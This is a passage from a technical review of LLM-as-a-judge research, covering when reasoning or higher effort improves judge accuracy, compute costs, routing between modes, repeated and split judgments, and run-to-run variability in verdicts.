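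### Three ways reasoning can affect a verdict

To explain the mixed results, Zhang and colleagues read individual judgments and described three patterns. Reasoning can provide a check that the verdict depends on, repeat a choice that was already obvious, or bring in irrelevant considerations.

Their example of a useful check is a JudgeBench mathematics problem. The solution requires the number of times 7 divides the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes one extra factor because it is 7 × 7:

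⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

The brackets mean rounding down. Response B missed the extra factor, but without reasoning the judge still chose it because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation, found the mistake and chose Response A.

In an easy case from RM-Bench, another test set for judges, the question was why Mars looks red. One response correctly named iron oxide and the other named copper oxide. The judge picked the correct response with and without reasoning, so reasoning used more compute without changing the verdict.

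Reasoning led the judge to the wrong answer on a JudgeBench question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. Without reasoning, it correctly chose response B. With reasoning, it criticized B for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, decided that the question was mainly about vibration sense, and chose A.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a case of irrelevant considerations, but the excerpts can be read another way. The reasoning judge had also settled on the wrong multiple-choice option, so it may have lacked the medical knowledge. The judge without reasoning may have been right by luck, since it preferred B partly because B was more detailed, and the same preference for detail led it to the wrong answer in the mathematics problem.

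Three selected cases cannot show how often each pattern occurs, but they suggest why reasoning helps so little on knowledge questions. Thinking for longer may let a judge catch an error in a calculation without giving it a fact it never learned.

### The cost of thinking depends on what you count

The two Qwen3 studies seem to conflict on how much extra computation thinking requires. For the 4B judge, Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking needed about 1.8 times as much computation, while Zhang and colleagues report 6.25 times as many tokens.

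Most of the difference comes from whether the study counted the input. The first study estimated the computation for both reading the prompt and writing the reply. In the Reasoning section, reading accounted for about 77% of the plain judge's total, so although thinking multiplied the computation for writing by about 7.3, it multiplied the total by only 2.45. The second study counted only the tokens the judge generated, so its ratio was much higher.

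Both figures are correct, but they suit different users. Someone running an open model on their own hardware may care most about total computation. Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so a customer's bill can grow faster than the computation does. Waiting time also depends mainly on the length of the thinking.

By the first measure, thinking was more efficient than solved examples. Thinking raised the 4B judge's average accuracy by 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation, while seven examples raised it by 4.5 points for 8.2 times the computation. The examples require so much computation because each one adds a question, two answers and a verdict to the prompt. Providing a reference answer came closer to thinking, raising accuracy by 6.2 points for 1.4 times the computation, but that estimate leaves out the computation Claude used to write the reference.

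Reasoning also adds more tokens for some models and questions than for others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 1.7B judge used 19 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it. The 4B judge used 11.2 times as many on one general set of training pairs, but only 3.4 times as many on a safety set.

### Very small judges and larger ones

A judge needs some basic ability before thinking helps. Thinking raised the 0.6B Qwen3 model's accuracy from 63.97% to 83.03% on Chat and from 51.53% to 70.32% on Reasoning, but the model still scored below 50% on Chat Hard (46.60%) and Safety (48.11%).

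Jayarao and colleagues describe this as worse than random, but formatting may explain the shortfall. With thinking on, the model failed to give a readable verdict on 7.02% of Chat Hard items and 4.32% of Safety items. If those counted as errors, the model was right on about 50% of its readable verdicts in both sections, which is what guessing would produce. Seven solved examples raised its Safety score to 57.97%, so the model learned something from the examples that it did not work out by thinking.

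At the other end, the gains may shrink. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that handle images as well as text. Each judge compared two responses on one criterion at a time, such as logic or conciseness, and the researchers checked its choices against human annotators' on a test set of 1,425 judgments. The table shows average accuracy across criteria, in percent, first without thinking and then with it.

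| Judge | Open-ended tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.09 → 61.04 | 61.96 → 65.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.16 → 60.61 | 56.92 → 70.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.49 → 64.88 | 71.42 → 73.88 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.36 → 65.10 | 71.37 → 69.82 |

Both 8B judges improved on both kinds of task. The larger judges barely changed, except that Qwen3-VL-32B gained 2.5 points on reasoning tasks. The 38B judge lost about 1.5 points on those tasks, but that is only six or seven of 425 verdicts and could easily be noise.

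The biggest gain in the table, 13.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, may not come from reasoning alone. Qwen3-VL comes as two separately trained models, one with thinking and one without, so the gain includes any other effects of the different training. InternVL3.5 uses the same weights in both modes. With the weights held fixed, the gains at 8B were about 2 and 4 points.

Human annotators often preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. On reasoning prompts with such conflicts, the smaller Qwen judge (8B) without thinking gave different verdicts on at least one conflicting pair of criteria only 36% of the time, and otherwise stuck with the same response. With thinking, it gave different verdicts 83% of the time. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models can already separate the criteria without writing out their reasoning, so they have less to gain from thinking.

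This may not hold for judging correctness. For the reasoning tasks, the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses were right or both were wrong, to test other qualities. A judge therefore could not pick the better response by checking the final answer, which is where reasoning seemed to help the Qwen3 text judges most. Reasoning added 4.5 points for the 4B text judge and 5.7 for the 8B one, so the gains did not shrink steadily with size.

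The kind of reasoning training also matters. Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of an older 7B model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and charts. All three were better than the original at reasoning problems but worse at recognizing conflicts between criteria. The Qwen3 results indicate that learning to solve problems can help a model judge, but narrow training doesn't guarantee better judging.

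The largest judge in these on/off comparisons has 38 billion parameters, and none is a 2026 frontier model, so we can only infer how much reasoning helps frontier judges. A stronger model can probably spot many simple errors without reasoning, so it may gain little on an old test set like RewardBench. It could still gain a lot on proofs or programs that are hard for it, because those need the same kind of checking that smaller judges needed to do on simpler problems. Some of the newest models can't be compared this way because their reasoning can't be turned off.

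### When explanations made scores less accurate

Some earlier evidence points the other way. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared judges that gave a verdict immediately with judges that first wrote a brief explanation (chain-of-thought prompting). The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of which was a reasoning model.

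The study differed from the others in how it read the scores. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible token. Most experimenters take only the score that the model writes, and so discard the rest of this information. Wang and colleagues also calculated the average over all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

average score = Σ k × P(k)

where k runs from 1 to 9 and P(k) is the probability of score k. When they compared responses by these averages, the judges without chain-of-thought were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B scoring one response at a time, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without. For GPT-4o the difference was much smaller, at 87.4% and 88.0%.

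An invented example shows how an explanation can hurt. Suppose response A is slightly better than response B, and the judge's probabilities before any explanation are:

| | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 60% | 40% | 7.4 |
| Response B | 80% | 20% | 7.2 |

The most likely score is 7 for both, so reading only the written score gives a tie. The averages correctly put A ahead.

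Now suppose the judge writes an explanation before giving a score. An explanation that mentions a small flaw almost certainly leads to a 7, and one that mentions none almost certainly leads to an 8. If the explanations add no new information, the judge gives each score about as often as before. A then gets the higher score 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8), B gets it 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2), and the other 56% are ties. With half credit for ties, the judge's expected accuracy on this pair falls from 100% to 60%, because committing to a single explanation loses most of the slight preference for A that was in the probabilities.

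Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening, and their measurements are consistent with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Much of the benefit of averaging comes from pairs whose most likely scores are tied. Without an explanation, GPT-4o had such ties on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the averages were 72% accurate on those pairs.

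When the judge had to name the better response instead of scoring each one, explanations mostly helped. With Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, accuracy on human-labeled MT-Bench pairs was 75.4% with an explanation and 33.4% without. GPT-4o on RewardBench was the exception, doing slightly better without an explanation. So an explanation can add information by working through the comparison, but it can also remove information by narrowing the probabilities. For a weak judge comparing two long answers at once, the gain seems to outweigh the loss.

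This is compatible with the gains for reasoning models, because the Qwen3 and Multi-Crit studies all used the judge's written choice between two responses and did not retest averaged scores. Longer thinking might concentrate the probabilities on even fewer scores, or it might add enough information to make up for the loss. Running the judge several times and averaging its scores could restore some of the spread, but each extra run would take as much compute as the first.

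### Choosing when to reason

Reasoning helps on some pairs and wastes tokens on others, so it makes sense to use it only where it is likely to help. A program that makes this choice is called a router. Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER, which uses the question and both responses to determine whether the judge should reason.

Its basic version solves this problem:

maximize E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

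Here z is the question with its two responses, and a is the choice to reason or not. The reward r is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. c is the cost, C is the budget, and E is the average over all pairs. A verdict without reasoning has a cost of 1, so a budget of 4 allows an average cost four times as high.

Suppose half of a judge's work is mathematics and half is chat, with these invented figures:

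| | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without reasoning | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 90% | 91% |
| Cost without reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| Cost with reasoning | 8 | 4 |

A judge that never reasons averages 80% accuracy and uses 1 unit of compute per pair. One that always reasons averages 90.5% and uses 6 units. If the average is limited to 4.5 units, the best policy is to reason on all the mathematics pairs and none of the chat pairs, which gives an accuracy of (90 + 90)/2 = 90% and uses (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 units. Reasoning on a random 70% of pairs would use the same amount of compute but reach only about 87.4%. Reasoning takes less extra compute per pair in chat, but each extra unit raises accuracy by about a third of a point there, compared with almost three points in mathematics.

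The policy runs into trouble if the work changes. If mathematics grows to 80% of the pairs, the average cost rises to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, well over the budget. The full version of RACER therefore plans for the worst case:

maximize min E[r(z, a)] subject to max E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

The minimum and maximum are taken over all mixes of pairs within a set distance of the training data. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the example, allowing a divergence of about 0.19 covers every mix from 20% to 80% mathematics. To stay within budget at 80% mathematics, the router can turn reasoning on for only 62.5% of the mathematics pairs. If the mix stays at half and half, protecting against a shift in the mix lowers accuracy from 90% to 86.25%.

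RACER finds its worst cases by reweighting the training data. It gives more weight to pairs the router currently gets wrong when calculating accuracy, and to expensive pairs when calculating cost. Training also penalizes cost, and the penalty rises when the router exceeds its budget and falls when it is under budget. The router is a small neural network trained on about 40,000 pairs that the judge had assessed in both modes.

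The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reasoning version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Random routing uses reasoning as often as RACER does, but on randomly chosen pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.32% | 1.00 |
| Random routing, budget 2.5 | 74.99% | 2.88 |
| RACER, budget 2.5 | 80.41% | 2.45 |
| Always reason | 79.93% | 4.12 |

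RACER slightly beat always reasoning at about 60% of the cost. A router can do this because the judge without reasoning is right on some pairs that the reasoning judge gets wrong. With Qwen3-4B on Chat Hard, a perfect router would have scored 82.75%, the share of items that at least one mode got right, compared with 78.79% for always reasoning. A real router cannot achieve that full gain, because some of the differences between the modes are random.

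Routing saves less when reasoning uses far more tokens and helps on many pairs. For the 1.7B Qwen3 judge, reasoning increased token use 19-fold, so a budget of 4 allowed it on only a small share of pairs. RACER reached 72.2% accuracy, well short of the 78.35% for always reasoning. Across the three Qwen3 sizes, it beat three earlier routers at the same budget by 0.6 to 1.1 points, but in two of the three cases it used slightly more of the budget than the best of them, which may explain part of its lead.

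The worst-case protection, which guards against unexpected costs, has had less testing than the basic idea. Zhang and colleagues turned it off in the benchmark tests and tested it separately by training a router on safety pairs, where reasoning cost little, and applying it to pairs where reasoning cost more. The protected router stayed within its budget but was less accurate than the unprotected one, much as in the worked example. Its user also has to guess beforehand whether future work will cost more or less than the training data.

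A simpler approach would be to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. Zhang and colleagues put this yes/no question to the Qwen3 judges in their non-reasoning mode. The judges answered yes on at least 99.5% of pairs, so the result was almost identical to reasoning every time. Developers train models with adaptive thinking to make this choice, so the failure of a prompt on small Qwen3 models is weak evidence of how well those models choose.

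## Whether raising the effort level improves accuracy further

Raising the effort level of a judge that already reasons affects accuracy less predictably than turning reasoning on. Four studies varied a judge's effort level and checked its verdicts against trusted labels. Some judges made far fewer errors at higher effort, but one was no more accurate when it reasoned four times as long.

### Where more effort changed little

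Grayzel found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged proofs equally accurately at its default setting and at high effort. The test used 200 proofs chosen at random from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judge read the problem, a reference solution and the attempted proof, then passed or failed the proof. Its verdict counted as correct if it matched an expert's.

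| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 200 proofs | Default | High |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens per proof | about 2,400 | about 10,400 |
| Total cost | $7.07 | $28.61 |
| Agreement with the expert | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Wrong passes | 29 | 26 |
| Wrong fails | 3 | 6 |

High is also this model's documented default, but the token counts show that the two runs differed.

The last two rows follow from the F1 scores that Grayzel reports. F1 combines both kinds of error in one number:

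F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct passes, FP the number of wrong passes and FN the number of wrong fails. At 84% agreement there are 32 errors, so the default F1 of 0.771 implies 54 correct passes (108/140) and the high-effort F1 of 0.761 implies 51 (102/134). The experts passed 57 proofs, so the judge wrongly failed 3 at default effort and 6 at high effort.

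Equal accuracy at two settings does not prove that effort has no effect, because a test on 200 proofs can miss a small one. Ten of the 200 verdicts changed between the settings. Since agreement stayed the same, five of them must have gone from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. When a judge grades the same items twice, only the items that change affect the difference in accuracy. With g verdicts gained, l lost and n items in total:

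difference = (g − l) / n = (5 − 5) / 200 = 0

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n = √10 / 200 ≈ 0.016

The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of −3.1 to +3.1 points. This rules out a large effect, but the true effect could still be a gain or loss of about 3 points. The real uncertainty is probably a little greater, because the 200 proofs cover only 30 problems, and a judge that misunderstands one problem may misgrade several attempts at it.

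Pairing the verdicts narrows the interval considerably. It would have been about 7 points each way if each setting had graded its own separate sample of 200 proofs. Even with pairing, narrowing it to one point each way would take about 1,900 proofs if 5% of verdicts still changed between settings. The cost may be enough to decide whether to use the higher setting before that many proofs are graded. A true gain of 3 points would mean six more correct verdicts per 200 proofs for an extra $21.54, or about $3.60 per additional correct verdict.

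High effort may have made Gemini slightly stricter. It passed 77 proofs instead of 83, so eight of the ten changed verdicts must have gone from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

Effort also made almost no difference on an easier task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on many subjects. Ten reasoning models, given the correct answers, then marked each response right or wrong. Each model ran at low and medium effort with three prompts of increasing detail, making 60 judge setups. The setups averaged 96.5% accuracy. The table shows how much verdicts differed, on average, between setups that differed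 in only one choice.

| What differed | Accuracy (points) | Switch rate | Leniency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, low or medium | 0.1 | 2.0% | 2.3 |
| Detail of the prompt | 0.4 | 2.5% | 18.1 |
| Judge model | 1.2 | 4.1% | 23.2 |

None of the effort differences was statistically significant. Some of the 2.0% switch rate is probably noise between identical runs. The prompt and the model mattered much more than effort, mainly by changing the direction of the errors. Wrong passes made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

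This test could not have shown much improvement, because all 60 setups already agreed on 429 of the 600 answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also used the judges' own verdicts to label most of the answers. They accepted any verdict that at least 90% of the setups shared, which gave them 553 labels, and they labeled the other 47 answers by hand. A mistake that nearly all the setups made would therefore count as correct.

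Those 47 answers are the most useful here because they would include any cases that medium effort regularly solved and low effort missed, since the setups would have split about evenly on them. Changing the effort switched 13.5% of the verdicts on these answers, or about six, but accuracy differed by only 0.3 points because the changes went both ways.

The study also compared only low and medium effort, and the two settings may produce very similar amounts of thinking. One of its ten judges was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose effort setting barely changed how much it thought in the TaxoBench tests.

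### Where more effort helped

In the same proof-grading study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 72% of proofs at minimal effort and 84% at xhigh. Grayzel measured this on a different, exploratory sample of 200 proofs and gives no confidence interval. But even if the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gain.

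At minimal effort, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 3.5 points higher than a judge that failed every proof would have. The benchmark's totals imply that experts passed 63 of these 200 proofs, so such a judge would have scored 68.5%.

A much stronger judge also improved at higher effort. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, studied questions that require combining several facts, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. A response can get every step right and still give the wrong final answer. In one example, the reasoning established that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, but the final answer named the other film.

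Three small models produced 2,598 such responses. Two people labeled each one, and another settled their disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged every response on five criteria:

- whether the final answer is correct;
- whether the evidence supports each step;
- whether the reasoning addresses the question;
- whether the reasoning leads to the answer given;
- whether it is enough to establish the correct answer.

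| GPT-5.6 Sol's effort | Average agreement with human labels | Average failure F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.88% | 0.897 |
| Medium | 97.96% | 0.902 |
| High | 99.07% | 0.962 |

Failure F1, which uses the same formula as before but counts failures instead of passes, rose by 0.066 from low to high effort (95% interval 0.050 to 0.082). Agreement rose by only 1.19 points (interval 0.90 to 1.50), but that removed more than half of the errors.

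Agreement and failure F1 look so different because failures are rare. Only 134 of the 2,598 responses gave an answer that their reasoning did not lead to. On that criterion, the published figures imply that the high-effort judge missed 7 failures and raised 10 false alarms, which gives an agreement of 99.35% and a failure F1 of 0.937. Doubling both kinds of error would lower agreement only to 98.7% but failure F1 to 0.88, so F1 is more informative for a judge meant to catch rare failures.

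Nearly all of the improvement came between medium and high. A study that stopped at medium would have reported that effort hardly matters.

High effort did not bring the judge's overall rate of fully reliable responses closer to the humans' rate. The judge's rate was 1.54 points lower than the humans' at low effort and 1.85 points lower at high effort, so the extra thinking would not have helped a researcher who needed only the overall rate. More individual labels were correct at high effort, but the remaining errors were still more often too strict than too lenient.

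### Finding what a clinical note leaves out

Missing information is harder for a judge to find than wrong information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that how much more effort helped with this depended on the prompt. They studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. Published audits find that omissions are the scribes' most common error.

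The researchers checked notes against the consultation transcripts, then made a flawed copy of each by removing one fact, such as a drug allergy. The judge scores each note on its own. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the complete one, with half credit for ties. Guessing gives 0.5.

Without reasoning, eight judge designs scored from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to the judge having no text to check when a fact is missing, as it does when a statement is false.

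They then raised the judge's reasoning effort on a held-out set of 131 omissions from 47 consultations. They kept each prompt the same and raised the token cap from 1,024 to 12,000 to leave room for the judge's reasoning.

| Prompt | None | Medium | High | Change from none to high (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: check accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
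| Plain, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Hand-written for omissions, with eight examples | 0.635 | | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
| Written by an automatic optimizer | 0.546 | | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |

These comparisons start from no reasoning, so they partly repeat the result of turning reasoning on. With the plain prompt, most of the gain came by medium effort. Going from medium to high added only 0.029, which could easily be noise, since three runs of the same prompt without reasoning ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

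The optimizer's prompt gained the most from reasoning, probably because it instructs the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A judge limited to a short answer has no room to do that. The optimizer had tested all its candidate prompts without reasoning, so it could not measure how much this strategy helps a judge that can reason. The hand-written prompt was one of the best without reasoning and improved very little with it.

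In practice, a judge sees a single note with no complete copy to compare it with, and effort made a bigger difference in this setting. At high effort, the judge using the optimizer's prompt gave nearly every complete note 10 out of 10, so Fox and colleagues could flag any note with a lower score. By majority vote over three runs, this rule caught 32.1% of the held-out omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the complete notes. With the same prompt but no reasoning, the judge caught 10.3% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the complete notes. High effort raised the cost per note from $0.008 to $0.046.

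The rule did not transfer to real notes from commercial scribes, where it flagged 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier check had found no problem. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold on those notes, the rule caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Extra effort also did not help when the note still mentioned the removed fact in another section. On those pairs, paired discrimination stayed between 0.495 and 0.546 for all four prompts.

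### Splitting or repeating the task instead

The same computation can be used for several short judgments instead of one long one. On the clinical notes, splitting the task worked better than raising the effort. In Fox and colleagues' two-stage version, a first call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then marks whether each fact appears in the note. With no reasoning at the checking stage, this version scored 0.786 on the same held-out omissions, compared with 0.699 for the best single-score judge at high effort. An early trial on 38 pairs gave 0.828, but the larger test is the better estimate.

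The list of facts accounts for only part of this gain. Adding a similar list to the plain prompt, still without reasoning, raised its score from 0.570 to 0.634, about a third of the way to 0.786. The rest seems to come from requiring a separate verdict on each fact, which prevents a single omission from being overlooked in an overall score.

The two-stage method resembles the way the researchers built the test, which might favor it. But a simpler fact-checking method with entirely different prompts reached 0.801, so the advantage does not depend on one particular design. The two-stage method scored only 0.650 on the few held-out pairs with added or altered content, because an invented statement does not remove any true fact from the note.

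Splitting has a similar advantage in mathematical reasoning. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which the judge must find the first wrong step, if there is one. A solution has 7.56 steps on average, so judging each step separately takes about as much compute as judging the whole solution eight times and taking a majority vote. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

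| Judge | One pass | Eight passes, majority vote | Each step separately | Each step, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, performance rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens, but the extra tokens here came from more calls, so none of these results shows what would happen if a judge reasoned eight times as long before a single verdict. The gains also shrink as the number of calls grows. The setting in the last column uses about 60 calls per solution, which raised the larger DeepSeek model's performance by 7.3 points over a single pass.

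Repeating a judgment helps only if the rule for combining verdicts suits the kind of errors the judge makes. Grayzel ran three cheap judges four times each on the same 200 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the experts ranged from 82.9% to 87.5% across runs and averaged 85.1%. A majority vote over three of its runs gave 84.7%, no better than the average single run. Counting a proof as passed only if all three runs passed it gave 88.8%, because most of this judge's errors were wrong passes, and some of those appeared in only one or two runs.

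Grayzel also combined the three models, running each once on the full benchmark. Precision is the share of a judge's passes that the expert also passed, and recall is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passed.

| Judge, 1,000 proofs | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 64.0% | 95.3% |
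| Pass if at least two pass | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% |

The choice between the unanimous rule and the majority vote depends mainly on which error is worse. Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would agree with the experts most often on 600 proofs not used in the exploration, but it tied with the majority vote at 87.3%. The trade-off between precision and recall appeared again on these proofs and on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 proofs. However, the ranking of the individual models changed, with Gemma-4-31B going from worst to best on ProofBench and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from best to worst.

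For this task, getting a few cheap verdicts was a better use of money than running an expensive judge at high effort. One run of all three models cost $1.73 per 200 proofs, compared with $28.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. On the sample where Grayzel ran both, the unanimous rule averaged 90.2% agreement over four runs, and Gemini scored 84.0% in its single run.

### Why the results disagree

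Putting the effort comparisons side by side makes it easier to test the possible explanations.

| Task | Judge | Effort | Result | What the judge could check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | default to high | 84% to 84% | reference solution |
| Proofs | GPT-OSS-120B | minimal to xhigh | 72% to 84% | reference solution |
| Answers to hard questions | ten models | low to medium | 0.1-point difference | correct answer |
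| Multi-hop responses | GPT-5.6 Sol | low to medium | 97.88% to 97.96% | source passages or correct answer, depending on the criterion |
| Multi-hop responses | GPT-5.6 Sol | medium to high | 97.96% to 99.07% | the same |
| Clinical omissions, plain prompt | a GPT model | none to high | 0.570 to 0.670 | transcript |
| Clinical omissions, hand-written prompt | the same | none to high | 0.635 to 0.649 | transcript |

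**A ceiling on accuracy.** An easy test can hide differences between judges. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two versions of the Skywork-Critic judge, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored only 4 points apart on RewardBench. When judges had to pick the best of ten responses from a single model, the small version closed 4% of the gap between the model's default response and the best possible choice, and the large version closed 18%. An easy test could hide the benefit of effort in the same way, which probably explains much of the result on Humanity's Last Exam.

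However, a ceiling doesn't fully explain these results. GPT-5.6 Sol was already at 98% agreement, and its errors still fell by half. Nor can a ceiling alone explain the Gemini result, since three cheap judges reached 90.2% on the same proofs. More thinking may not resolve some disagreements about proofs. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 disputed proofs at xhigh effort without seeing the earlier grades, it agreed with the expert on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. Of the 45 proofs that all three cheap judges wrongly passed on the full benchmark, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5, which the judges could not give because their prompt allowed only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

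Higher effort may help less when the judge is given the correct answer, because comparing a response with that answer takes little reasoning. The results on Humanity's Last Exam and for Gemini fit this explanation, but GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points even with a reference solution. None of these studies tested the same judge at several effort levels both with and without a reference. The closest comparison is the clinical prompt with and without a list of facts, where the gains of 0.065 and 0.101 are too uncertain to tell apart.

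**The size or strength of the judge** cannot alone explain when more effort helps. Weak judges may have more to gain, but GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong model and it gained. Effort made almost no difference on average across the ten judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, which included GPT-OSS-120B.

Differences in the effort levels compared could alone produce much of the disagreement, though the published data cannot separate them from differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B's effort was raised from minimal to xhigh on proofs, but only from low to medium on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini started from a default that already used 2,400 thinking tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only above medium, whereas with the plain clinical prompt, most of the gain came below medium.

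The structure of the task is the best-supported explanation, because Fox and colleagues changed the prompt and the structure while using the same pairs and, for the judging itself, the same model. Raising the effort level added about 0.10 with one prompt and almost nothing with another, and separate verdicts on each fact beat every single-score judge they tried. These results show that structure matters for finding omissions, but they don't explain why Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently with the same proof-grading prompt.

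### Whether long reasoning can make a judge worse

A model that keeps thinking may also abandon a correct answer, a problem researchers call overthinking. The evidence comes from models solving problems, not judging. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to make two open models think for 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

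The diminishing returns are clear, but the evidence of harm on these problems is weaker than it looks. One problem in 60 is 1.7 points, so the final drop of 0.9 points is less than one problem. Zhou and colleagues also report that from about 7,000 tokens onward, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. From 8,000 tokens on, they counted 61 changes for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of 18 among 60 problems would lower accuracy by 30 points, yet the accuracy they report is slightly higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the same 60 problems.

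The decline was larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, or about five fewer correct answers. On another mathematics set, the best token budget was about 1,000 for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

Overthinking can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. It then raised the possibility of double counting and changed its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong and classed 67.5% of them as this kind of mistaken self-correction.

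A judge could change a correct verdict to a wrong one in the same way, and Gemini's five lost verdicts on the proofs may include examples. But none of the four effort studies found a clear fall in a judge's accuracy at higher effort. One reason may be that a named effort level lets the model stop on its own, while budget forcing makes it continue.

### Judging research proposals

More effort may also do little when the judge has no fact or calculation to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable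 5 agreed 60% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, that score has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance even though it cannot run without reasoning. These scores compare different models, so they don't show whether any one of them would do better at a higher effort level.

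## How much verdicts change between identical runs

When Grayzel raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort, ten of its 200 verdicts changed. Some might have changed in a second run at the same setting, because language models often give different outputs for identical inputs. Such a rerun may disagree with the first run on anywhere from one verdict in a thousand to more than one in ten, depending on the judge, the temperature and how close the two responses are.

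### Why identical requests get different verdicts

At temperature 1, the software picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. At any temperature above 0, two runs of a reasoning judge can start to differ within the first few words of their thinking.

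Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the probabilities themselves can still vary slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that has no values between 1 and about 1.0078:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

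(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

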